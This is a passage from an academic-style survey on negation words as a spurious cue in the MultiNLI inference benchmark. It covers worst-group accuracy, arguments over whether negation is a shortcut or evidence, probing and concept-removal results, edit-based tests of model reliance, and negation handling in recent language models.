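An error printed next to a score also needs an explanation of what it measures. In the audit, the reported errors are 2.3 points for standard training and 0.0 for DFR, but these describe variation between seeds. All the seeds share one test set, so DFR's score still has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

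### When the groups are genres

In November 2026, Marchenko and Somov reported worst-group scores on MultiNLI in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, but their groups are the ten genres and don't involve the negation attribute. They gave a language model an instruction and asked it only whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. For each genre, they averaged the model's accuracy on contradictions with its accuracy on all other pairs, then took the lowest average as the worst-group score. With the initial instruction, Gemma 3 12B scored 83.8 percent.

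That figure cannot be compared with BERT's 66.4 percent. Random guessing scores 50 percent on their task and 33 percent on the three-label task, and every genre includes hypotheses with and without negation words. If the four negation words are as common as in the split's training set, they appear in 2.6 percent of non-contradiction pairs. A model that got all of these pairs wrong would lose at most 1.3 points on their measure, but would score zero on the worst group of the negation split.

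Their statistical results do carry over. They asked whether automatically rewritten instructions improve the worst group, and compared each reported gain with what luck alone would produce. To estimate this, they resampled the test pairs 4,000 times and calculated every instruction's gain in each resample. They then subtracted each instruction's observed gain, to simulate no instruction being better than the original, and recorded the largest remainder in each resample. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best of 36 instructions gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that luck alone would give the best of 36 on average. On MultiNLI, the best gain passed this test.

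The number of groups also affected the outcome. When Marchenko and Somov divided the same MultiNLI pairs into ten random groups, the number of statistically significant gains fell from 17 to zero, though the model's answers had not changed. Dividing the negation split further, for example by negation word, could also make significant gains disappear.

They also found a case in which worst-group accuracy understated an improvement. In a test on toxic comments in six languages, one instruction raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. Worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points because German had become the lowest. They therefore track the initially worst group separately. On the negation split, reporting all six group accuracies would serve the same purpose and show whether a gain came from the neutral or the entailment pairs.

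## Whether a negation word is a shortcut or evidence

A low worst-group score shows that a model makes many mistakes when a negation word accompanies an unusual label, but not how the model should treat the word. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example in which the word "not" is needed to determine the label. The premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", and the label is contradiction.

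The split's word list omits "not", so this pair counts as a contradiction without negation. Replacing "not" with "never" keeps the label the same but moves the pair to the group of contradictions with negation. A model might then correctly answer "contradiction" either because it has compared "never grow" with the premise or only because "never" usually appears with that label. Researchers disagree about whether the link between the word and the label is a flaw in the data or part of what negation means.

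### No single word should give the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In what they call a competency problem, knowing that a word is present leaves all labels equally likely. With three labels, this means

P(label | word) = 1/3 for every word and every label.

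Their reason is that meaning comes from how words combine. In film reviews, "amazing" usually signals praise, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. The correlation reflects what reviewers tend to write, and a model that uses it may not understand the review. They apply the same reasoning to inference and find it "surprising and problematic" that even "not" gives a strong signal about the label.

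On this view, "never" may contribute to the answer in the differential pair, but only in combination with "grow" and the premise. By itself, the word should leave the probability of contradiction at one third. In the split's training set, however, 76 percent of hypotheses with one of the four words are contradictions.

Gardner and colleagues model how annotators' habits could produce such a gap. In their model, a worker draws sentence pairs from a collection that meets the condition. When the word appears with any label but the favoured one, the worker discards the pair with probability r and draws again. With two labels, the favoured label's share among pairs with the word becomes 1/(2 − r). With three labels, it is 1/(3 − 2r), so a share of 76 percent corresponds to r = 0.84, as if workers had discarded 84 percent of the entailment and neutral pairs that contained a negation word. Nobody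 writes sentences this way, but the model approximates the outcome. It also implies that collecting more pairs from the same workers would not help, because the share would settle at the biased value.

To test whether a word breaks the condition, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n ),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is 1/3. They tested about 28,000 words in SNLI and corrected for the number of tests, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact. Treating the four negation words as one feature, the split's training counts give

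z = (0.761 − 0.333) / √( 0.333 × 0.667 / 14,671 ) ≈ 110.

The test also flags much weaker correlations, since a feature this common fails if more than about 35 percent of its occurrences have the same label. "Not" and its contractions would fail too if, as estimated earlier, about 40 percent of their occurrences are in contradictions. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which a ranking by PMI would miss because their correlation with the label is slight. Balancing the four negation words would therefore leave MultiNLI far from meeting the condition.

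These slight correlations can affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, inputs in which one sentence was a single word and the other was empty. The model's probability of contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for contradiction than for the 50 with the lowest. Such inputs are unnatural, and the effect might be smaller with a full premise and hypothesis.

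Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words is not enough. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word is balanced, since it occurs once with each label. A model can still memorize the four phrases, and may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then longer combinations, but a dataset with every combination balanced would leave nothing to learn.

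They also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable, since people fall back on the usual meaning of words when the context is unclear. They suggest that "not" may be a genuine sign of contradiction. A model that cannot work out a MultiNLI pair with a negation word does best to guess "contradiction", which is right 76 percent of the time. But how well this guess works depends on who wrote the sentences. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) says the correlation comes from crowdsourcing and is absent from more naturally produced text, and in ContractNLI the correlation is reversed.

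### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues ask what would happen to the label if the word changed. They define two quantities for a word and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another suitable word replaced this one, among examples that contain the word and have label y.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would produce label y, among examples that lack the word and have a different label.

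A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the sentiment unchanged. The researchers call such features irrelevant. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. Negation words have a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so they can be both necessary and spurious.

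In the differential pair, replacing "never" with "surely" gives "The differential will surely grow", which no longer contradicts the premise, so "never" is necessary for the contradiction. But the word does not produce a contradiction in every sentence. "The differential will never grow" contradicts the premise, while "Banks will never abolish the differential" does not, because the premise contains no information about whether banks will abolish it.

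More generally, negating the main claim of a hypothesis turns entailment into contradiction and contradiction into entailment, while a neutral hypothesis stays neutral. This gives a rough figure for sufficiency. The split's training set has 67,376 entailments and 66,630 neutral pairs without a negation word. If adding one always negated the main claim, the probability of sufficiency for contradiction would be

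67,376 / (67,376 + 66,630) ≈ 0.50.

That is higher than "low" suggests, but still far from sufficient.

To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had RoBERTa-large replace the feature with other words and then labelled the results themselves. Their estimates are 0.8 for negation and 0 for an artificial punctuation mark, but these come from only 20 randomly chosen examples. Even if all 20 concerned negation, the true value for negation could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.92. Joshi and colleagues also give an example where negation is unnecessary. The premise describes a woman as happy, and in the hypothesis she angrily predicts that something will fail, using the word "not". Her anger contradicts the premise with or without that word.

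These estimates concern contradictions, but negation can be just as necessary in the rare groups. "There was silence for a moment" entails that no one spoke. If "someone" replaces "no one", the label becomes contradiction.

### Why counting cannot separate habit from meaning

Joshi and colleagues trace the correlation to two sources. One is a common cause, such as a worker's habit, that influences both word choice and the label. The other is the effect of the word itself on the label. They say both operate at once in inference data.

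Counting how often a negation word appears with each label does not show whether the word is a shortcut or evidence. Two datasets could each have 100 hypotheses that contain "never", of which 76 are contradictions, so that P(contradiction | never) is 76 percent in both. In the first, workers use "never" only in side remarks that have no bearing on the label, but they add more of these remarks to contradictions. Removing the word changes no labels, so its probability of necessity is 0. In the second, "never" always negates the main claim, and removing it changes the label of all 76 contradictions, so its probability of necessity is 1.

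Negation exchanges entailment and contradiction, so the label a negation word predicts depends on which claims people choose to negate. If workers had negated supported and contradicted claims equally often, negated hypotheses would be entailments as often as contradictions, though "never" would still reverse the label of each claim. Negation words correlate with contradiction because workers mostly deny claims that the premise supports, and the meaning of negation makes those denials contradictions.

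### What models retain after balancing

If a negation word is necessary, a model trained on balanced data should still represent it. To test this, Joshi and colleagues compared negation with a feature they had made irrelevant. They edited MultiNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!", and 90 percent of those were labeled neutral.

They trained RoBERTa-large in the standard way and with four methods that weaken the correlation between feature and label: subsampling, group DRO, product of experts and debiased focal loss. The last two give less weight to examples that a deliberately biased model already predicts well. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal representation whether the feature is present. Random guessing would be right half the time. They also measured compression, the factor by which using the probe shortens an encoded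 record of which examples contain the feature. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

| Training method | Negation: probe accuracy | Negation: compression | "!!": probe accuracy | "!!": compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 2.6 | 100% | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 87.8% | 2.6 | 97.7% | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 89.8% | 2.8 | 100% | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 88.9% | 2.8 | 99.9% | 42.9 |
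| Debiased focal loss | 89.2% | 2.9 | 100% | 48.5 |

Subsampling and group DRO made "!!" much harder to extract, but no method made negation harder to extract. Negation sometimes became slightly easier to extract, but this may be noise, so the lack of any decrease is more informative. However, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model might not use it.

In a cleaner, synthetic comparison, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of ten integers. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two integers matched, whether or not the sequence contained a 2. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label, much as negation exchanges entailment and contradiction. As they weakened the correlation between 2 and the label, the presence of a 2 became harder to extract from networks trained on the first task, but it remained easy to extract in the second, even with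 no correlation.

### Removing negation from the representation

Joshi and colleagues also tried to delete the features with iterative null-space projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to detect a feature in the representation, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. Deleting "!!" had little effect on inference accuracy. Negation was harder to delete, and accuracy eventually dropped suddenly.

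We would expect this if the model relies on the word, but INLP can also damage a model that doesn't. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested INLP on MultiNLI with the split's four negation words and two labels, contradiction and everything else. They started with a "clean" RoBERTa model, whose training pairs either all had the negation attribute or all lacked it, so it could not learn the correlation. Deleting negation should not have affected this model, but its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing whenever negation and the label were correlated in the data used for deletion. The detector had also learned features of the inference task, so INLP deleted those too.

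Joshi and colleagues had removed the correlation before applying INLP, the only condition under which Kumar and colleagues saw no such collapse on MultiNLI. Still, each round of INLP deletes another direction, so a late, sudden drop could reflect general damage. Ravuru and Srivastava's results are also hard to interpret. They used another deletion method, LEACE, to remove all the surface features they had verified, and BERT's accuracy on the matched MultiNLI pairs fell by about 15 points. Negation was only one of those features, so how much it contributed to the drop is unknown.

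Better deletion methods may not solve the problem. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) estimate the directions for the task and for the unwanted feature together, so that they can delete only the latter. Their method removed "!!" from a clean BERT model without loss of accuracy. But it assumes that the unwanted feature has no effect on the label once the relevant features are known, which holds for "!!" but not for "never" in the differential pair.

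### Why balanced groups can differ in accuracy

Balancing makes the label independent of the negation attribute, but it does not make the groups equally difficult. Joshi and colleagues' explanation is that a necessary word affects the label only in combination with other words. To label "The differential will never grow", a model has to reverse a claim that the premise supports. To label "Over time the differential is no small sum" as an entailment, it has to treat "no small" as close in meaning to "hefty". Some groups may contain more difficult combinations, such as double negations or comparisons.

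There is no such difference with an irrelevant feature like "!!". When Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels and trained RoBERTa-large on pairs from one "!!" group, the model did about as well on the other group. They found large differences for a necessary feature, but they tested word overlap, not negation.

A model may therefore have unequal accuracy across groups in the negation split even if it no longer relies on the correlation. Even after subsampling, BERT misclassifies almost a third of the examples in its worst group, which may be partly because the sentences are harder and the training set is smaller.

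### Uninformative versus invariant

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two requirements that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "spurious". A feature is uninformative if it does not help to predict the label, which is what Gardner and colleagues require of every word. The label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature would never change the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) states the corresponding requirement for models, that changing irrelevant parts of the input should not change the prediction.

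Eisenstein uses a small grammar of restaurant reviews to show that neither property implies the other. Each review has a subject ("the pizza"), a verb that may be negated ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

For a feature that is invariant but informative, let the grammar produce praise of pizza and criticism of sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and criticism of pizza and praise of sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. Then

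P(praise | pizza) = (1 + α)/2.

If α is 0.8, 90 percent of pizza reviews are positive, although replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review.

Negation can show the opposite pattern. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews with a plain verb, as in "is delicious". The others have a negated verb and a negative adjective, as in "isn't disappointing". Let β₋ be the share of negative reviews with a plain verb. Since half the reviews are positive,

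P(praise | negated verb) = (1 − β₊) / [ (1 − β₊) + (1 − β₋) ].

With β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.6, only 20 percent of reviews with a negated verb are positive, so negation predicts a negative review. Negation on its own is uninformative when β₊ = β₋, and the adjective on its own is uninformative when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ = β₋ = 0.5. Even then, changing either the verb or the adjective alone reverses the sentiment.

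The same applies to the differential pair. A balanced dataset could make "never" uninformative, but the word would still reverse the meaning of the hypothesis. A model whose answer didn't depend on the word would give "The differential will grow" and "The differential will never grow" the same label, so it would get at least one of them wrong.

Eisenstein also points out that neither requirement distinguishes negation from the adjective, and that singling out negation "requires additional justification". Replacing "grow" with "shrink" also changes the label of the differential pair. For MultiNLI, the justification comes from knowing how the workers wrote, since other writers could easily use negation differently.

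Another option is to train the model to give the word the right amount of influence. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) proposes making a feature's average effect on the model's predictions equal its true average effect on the label, which is zero for an irrelevant feature. But negation can turn entailment into contradiction or contradiction into entailment, and these effects largely cancel in the average. If someone negated the main claim of all 191,504 unmarked hypotheses in the split's training set, 65 percent of the labels would change, while the share of contradictions would rise only from 30 to 35 percent. A model could match that average by making contradiction five points more likely for every negated sentence, without learning what negation does.

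### Right when the word misleads

Worst-group accuracy does not reward a model for ignoring negation words. Suppose that one model always answers "contradiction" when it sees one of the four words, another deletes the word before reading the sentence, and both otherwise reason perfectly. With the premise about the differential, they would answer as follows:

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Model that follows the word | Model that deletes the word |
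|---|---|---|---|
| The differential will never grow. | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Over time the differential is no small sum. | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Banks will never abolish the differential. | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |

If every group contained only sentences like these, both models would score zero on their worst group. Only a model that combined the word with the rest of the sentence and the premise would do well.

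The best argument for the benchmark is that the fault it targets is an error whether or not the negation word is necessary. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* describes that fault as predicting contradiction whenever a negation word is present. The benchmark also meets the demand of Gardner and colleagues for this one attribute, because the attribute would give no information about the label if all six groups had equal weight. A model's average accuracy on that mixture is at least as high as its worst-group accuracy, so a model cannot reach high worst-group accuracy by using the attribute alone.

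A bad score is harder to interpret because, according to Joshi and colleagues, a model might fail for two reasons. It may rely too heavily on the negation word because of the correlation in training, or it may not have learned how the word combines with others. Balancing addresses the first problem directly, while the second may require more varied examples or better pretraining. RoBERTa's higher worst-group accuracy after standard training suggests that the second problem causes some of BERT's errors.

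Kumar and colleagues offer a partial way to separate the two. They compare a model's accuracy A on pairs that go against the correlation with the accuracy A* of a clean model on the same pairs, and calculate

spuriousness score = | 1 − A / A* |.

If a model scored 66 percent and the clean model 75 percent, the result would be 0.12. If both scored 66 percent, the result would be zero, and the low accuracy would have to come from something other than the correlation. The comparison is imperfect because a clean model trained only on hypotheses without the four words has also had less training on negation.

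Some researchers nevertheless describe the aim as making a model ignore negation. Kumar and colleagues try to remove the concept from the model's representation. Ravuru and Srivastava call negation "logically independent of the inference relation", unlike sentiment words, which they regard as direct expressions of the label. They rewrite the sentence so that the label stays the same, whereas Joshi and colleagues replace the negation word and let the meaning change. Ravuru and Srivastava are partly right, since a writer can contradict the premise without a negation word, as in "The differential will stay the same". But a model given "The differential will never grow" needs the word "never" to recognize the contradiction.

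"Ignoring negation" makes more sense as a description of one part of a model's behaviour. Suppose its score for contradiction is

a × (negation attribute) + (a term that depends on the whole pair).

The constant a shifts a model toward contradiction by the same amount whenever one of the four words appears, and a model should not have this shift. The second term includes the proper use of negation. Park and colleagues' penalty on the negation direction mainly targets a. But a model can improve on the worst group either by reducing a or by getting better at the second term, and we can't tell from its accuracy which it did.

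## Testing whether a model relies on negation words

BERT has low accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word. The word may push BERT toward "contradiction", or sentences with negation may be harder to classify. Worst-group accuracy can be the same in both cases, but BERT's wrong answers should differ.

### The direction of the errors

Suppose two models each classify 200 neutral pairs, half of them with a negation word. With invented numbers, their answers might be:

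| | "Entailment" | "Neutral" (correct) | "Contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no negation word | 9 | 82 | 9 |
| Model A, negation word | 4 | 66 | 30 |
| Model B, no negation word | 9 | 82 | 9 |
| Model B, negation word | 17 | 66 | 17 |

Both models' accuracy drops from 82 to 66 percent. Model A answers "contradiction" in all of its additional errors and answers "entailment" less often than before, as one would expect if the negation word pulls it toward one label. Model B's additional errors are spread evenly among the labels, which looks more like guessing on hard sentences.

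Even a small group can be enough to show such a difference. BERT mislabels 33 of the 87 neutral pairs with negation in the official matched set. If the two wrong labels were equally likely, between 11 and 22 of those errors would be "contradiction" answers about 95 percent of the time. With Model A's proportions, 29 of them would be.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found many confident errors in BERT's worst group. These errors suggest that BERT was not guessing, but they do not show which wrong label it gave.

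The direction of the errors does not prove that a model relies on negation words either. Given the premise "Critics praised the film" and the hypothesis "The film never made a profit", a model might answer "contradiction" because praise suggests success. It might make the same mistake with "The film lost money", which has no negation word. Finding out whether "never" is responsible requires changing the sentence.

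### A pipeline that edits the cue out

Ravuru and Srivastava combine a check of the errors with edits to the text. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. **Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This step produced 625 candidates.
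2. **Checking the code.** Qwen3-32B compares each line of code with its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates and broken code, 172 patterns remained.
3. **Testing for association.** The researchers calculate how strongly each pattern predicts a label in 70 percent of the sample, then repeat the test on the other 30 percent. A pattern must be statistically significant and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. They keep the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage.
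4. **Comparing errors.** For a pattern associated with contradiction, they take pairs that match it but have another correct label. They measure how often the model calls these pairs contradictions, and compare that with the rate when the pattern is absent.
5. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the pattern no longer matches but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If a check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.

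For each edited pair, they then calculate

shift = P(contradiction | edited pair) − P(contradiction | original pair),

where P is the probability that the model gives. They conclude that a model relies on the pattern if the average shift is a drop of more than 3 percentage points and is significant at the 1 percent level.

The fourth step resembles the error table above, but it counts only errors in which the model predicts the associated label, and it applies a z-test with a threshold of about 2.3. On the invented numbers, Model A scores 3.7 and passes, while Model B scores 1.7 and fails. With ten times as many pairs, Model B would score 5.3 and pass too, although its errors do not favor any label. All ten patterns passed this step for both BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edits distinguish the patterns a model relies on from the rest.

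### What the edits showed about negation

Six of the ten patterns involve negation and predict contradiction:

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A negation word in the hypothesis | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | BERT and RoBERTa |
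| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

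The shifts appear to be specific to BERT, because RoBERTa's shifts were smaller than 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT relied on. The results on which patterns each model relied on were the same in all three of its training runs.

The first pattern uses the longer list of 21 forms, so it includes "not" and its contractions. The third pattern comes closer to the split's attribute, since "no" is the most common of the four words. The probability RoBERTa assigned to contradiction hardly changed when the edits removed the third pattern, but it dropped when they removed the second, which covers "never" and "nothing". RoBERTa may therefore rely on some negation words more than others.

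The average shift was 7.9 points, but the shift varied widely between pairs. In one of BERT's runs, the t-statistic for the 421 pairs was −5.75, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, so most pairs probably moved little while a minority moved a lot.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance. They are right in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. The pattern's average shift is close to that of the first pattern, and slightly larger relative to the variation between pairs. It failed the test mainly because there were only 27 pairs. The researchers estimate that the test had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and at their 1 percent threshold the chance would be nearer 15 percent. About 70 pairs with the same average and variation would have been enough to pass. The odds ratio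 of 10 is also uncertain, because the published figures are consistent with only six matching pairs, five of them contradictions.

### What else an edit changes

Ravuru and Srivastava caution that an edit cannot hold everything else in a sentence constant. In their published example, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take this form because no one knows the style. GPT-4o's edited version says that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". GPT-4o also deleted the word "all" twice from the premise.

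That single edit removed four patterns, so the researchers regard each shift as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. The edited hypothesis still denies the premise, and "cannot" is still a negation, though it is not on their list. The test therefore measures the effect of particular word forms and the changes that accompany their removal, rather than the effect of negation itself.

Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited inference pairs, five for each pattern, and judged that 45 clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect model's probability of contradiction would drop by up to 10 points on average, which is more than the drop for the plain negation pattern. On a more lenient reading, all 50 pairs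 kept their label, and this problem would not arise.

Another problem is that the edits start from the models' own training data. A model tends to be more confident about pairs it was trained on, so almost any rewording could lower its confidence. Rewording sentences but keeping their negation words would show how large this effect is.

Two comparisons suggest that these problems do not fully explain the results. BERT and RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, so wrong labels alone would not easily explain why BERT reacted to the third pattern and RoBERTa did not. The researchers also removed sentiment words from film reviews, and BERT's probabilities moved by less than 1 point on average. Classifying film reviews is an easier task with only two labels, so this is a limited control.

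The edited pairs for the negation patterns are all contradictions, so the shifts show that negation words contribute to BERT's confidence when "contradiction" is the right answer, but not directly that the same words cause its errors on neutral pairs and entailments. Those errors determine the worst-group score.

### Adding a negation that does not matter

An older test adds a negation without changing the original words. In 2018, Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development sets. The clause is always true, so the correct label stays the same.

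Average accuracy across six models on the matched set fell from 70.5 to 47.2 percent, and the best model's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 39.5 percent. At first sight, these drops look like strong evidence that the models relied on negation words.

But Naik and colleagues also tried "and true is true", which contains no negation. That clause alone reduced average accuracy to 53.3 percent, which accounts for about three quarters of the full drop. People's answers still matched the correct label 91 percent of the time. The remaining 6 points of the drop might come from "not", but also from "false" or the slightly greater length of the negated clause.

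The models wrongly answered "neutral" more often than on the original pairs, probably because the added words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. They did not wrongly answer "contradiction" more often. The test therefore isolates a model's ability to ignore an irrelevant clause, and most of the failure had little to do with negation.

"Not" may also be the wrong word for detecting the cue, since it is only slightly more common in contradictions than expected by chance. By contrast, when Wallace and colleagues (2019) added negation cues to SNLI hypotheses, accuracy fell almost to zero on examples whose correct label was entailment or neutral.

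Training on the added clause made a simple neural network disregard that clause, but not irrelevant negation in general. Naik and colleagues retrained the network on pairs that included the clause, and its accuracy on the test recovered to 68.9 percent. When the test used "and green is not red" instead, the network scored 49.0 percent.

### Adding a negation that does matter

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) took 500 MultiNLI pairs and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, where it could change the answer. Annotators then labelled the 1,500 new pairs.

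For example, the premise "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" entails "The lot had been vacant". Negating either sentence makes the pair a contradiction, and negating both restores the entailment.

| Accuracy after training on MultiNLI | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All development pairs | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Development pairs that already contain negation | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| New pairs, "not" in the premise | 65.6% | 66.2% |
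| New pairs, "not" in the hypothesis | 62.4% | 70.4% |
| New pairs, "not" in both | 63.6% | 63.6% |

This test measures whether a model can combine "not" with the rest of the pair. A low score does not by itself show that the model relies too much on the word, because a model can also fail by ignoring it. When only the hypothesis is negated, 47.6 percent of the new pairs are contradictions, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would get nearly half of them right.

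New sentences can be difficult for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues warn that the changes needed to build a test set may themselves lower accuracy. Adding 70 percent of the new pairs, about 1,000 examples, to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the rest only from 63.8 to 66.4 percent, although that is very few examples compared with the rest of MultiNLI.

The worst-group score could be low even though the second row of the table seems to show that ordinary negation causes no trouble. About half of the pairs in that row are contradictions, where following the cue gives the right answer. Good results on these can offset poor results on the neutral pairs and entailments.

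Hossain and colleagues also checked whether deleting the negation from 100 existing MultiNLI pairs would change the label. The label would stay the same in 83 percent of the neutral pairs and 78 percent of the entailments, but would change in 76 percent of the contradictions. The last figure is close to Joshi and colleagues' estimate of how often negation is necessary for a contradiction.

The figure for neutral pairs helps distinguish between the two explanations of BERT's errors. If a model could usually ignore the negation in a neutral pair and still answer correctly, its errors are less likely to come from difficulty in interpreting negation and more likely to come from the negation word's association with contradiction. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and included negations in the premise and forms outside the four-word list.

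### Negation in current language models

Later tests have mostly found the opposite fault, in which a model gives negation too little weight. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported low accuracy on most inference tests that focus on negation, including the pairs by Hossain and colleagues, and found that larger models did almost no better.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They checked whether each model preferred a correct ending, such as "mammal", to an incorrect one, such as "frog". The models were right 92 to 97 percent of the time without the negation and 45 to 58 percent with it.

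Although accuracy was low, Zhou and colleagues found that adding the negation moved the model's preference toward the correct ending in 95 to 98 percent of cases. They counted these cases as sensitive to negation, even if the shift was too small to correct the answer. For example, a model that assigns "frog" nine times the probability of "mammal" without the "not", and twice the probability with it, is sensitive but still gives the wrong answer.

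The researchers then restricted attention, which carries information between words, in the later layers of each network. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69 percent. Those layers had apparently been favouring words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "amphibian". They report the best result over all starting layers for the restriction, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

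*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked each question with and without a negation, as in "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. In the six models for which the researchers measured confidence, repetition was more common when the model was confident in its first answer.

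Larger models seemed to do better within one family. The smallest of three Gemma models repeated its answer in 61 percent of cases, and the largest in 37 percent. However, the questions are unusual, and a model might treat the "not" as a typing error.

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) studied more than 200 ways of expressing negation. Models were given additional training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text contains any of them. Training with prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable", raised the larger BERT model's accuracy on questions about passages with negation from 46.8 to 50.1 percent. Training with single words such as "not" raised it to only 48.3 percent.

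After training on examples from two inference tests about negation, BERT and RoBERTa scored above 99 percent on several parts of those tests, so Tan and Blanco trained them on SNLI instead to make the comparison informative. Near-perfect scores on familiar constructions may not carry over to others, as the earlier change from "false is not true" to "green is not red" showed.

These measurements do not test whether current models answer "contradiction" too readily when a hypothesis contains "never". A model that gives too little weight to "not" in a question could still give too much weight to "never" in an inference pair.

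### Choosing a test

| Test | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the wrong labels in each group | Do errors with negation words lean toward "contradiction"? | The meaning of a sentence may suggest the same wrong answer |
| Remove the word and keep the label | Does the word raise the probability of "contradiction"? | The edit changes other things too |
| Add an irrelevant negated clause | Can the model disregard a negation that has no bearing on the label? | Any added clause may distract it |
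| Negate the main verb and relabel the pair | Can the model use a negation that affects the label? | It may fail by ignoring "not" or by overreacting to it |
| Ask a question with and without "not" | Does the model change its answer when it should? | The task is not inference |

To explain the worst-group score, the second test would have to start from neutral pairs that a model wrongly labels as contradictions. If the 83 percent that Hossain and colleagues found holds for the split, about 990 of its roughly 1,195 neutral test pairs with a negation word would stay neutral without the negation. If deleting the word then changed the model's answer from "contradiction" to "neutral", that would suggest the word had caused the error. Changes from "neutral" to "contradiction" would show how often a small edit alters the answer for other reasons.

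## What the split leaves out of the other cues

The split tests only one cue. How much this matters depends on how much of the signal in the hypotheses the negation mark captures, and on whether training a model against one cue also reduces its reliance on others.

### The share of the signal

A program given only the negation mark can label 38.1 percent of the split's training pairs correctly, compared with 33.4 percent for always answering "entailment". The gain comes entirely from the marked pairs, where answering "contradiction" gets 11,158 contradictions right and 1,521 entailments wrong:

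(11,158 − 1,521) / 206,175 ≈ 4.7 percentage points.

When Gururangan and colleagues gave fastText the full hypotheses, it beat its baseline by 18.5 points on the matched test set and 17.1 on the mismatched one. The mark therefore gives roughly a quarter of that gain. The comparison is approximate because the test sets differ, and a better classifier than fastText would make the share smaller.

Information theory gives a second measure. If the labels have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the uncertainty about the label, in bits, is

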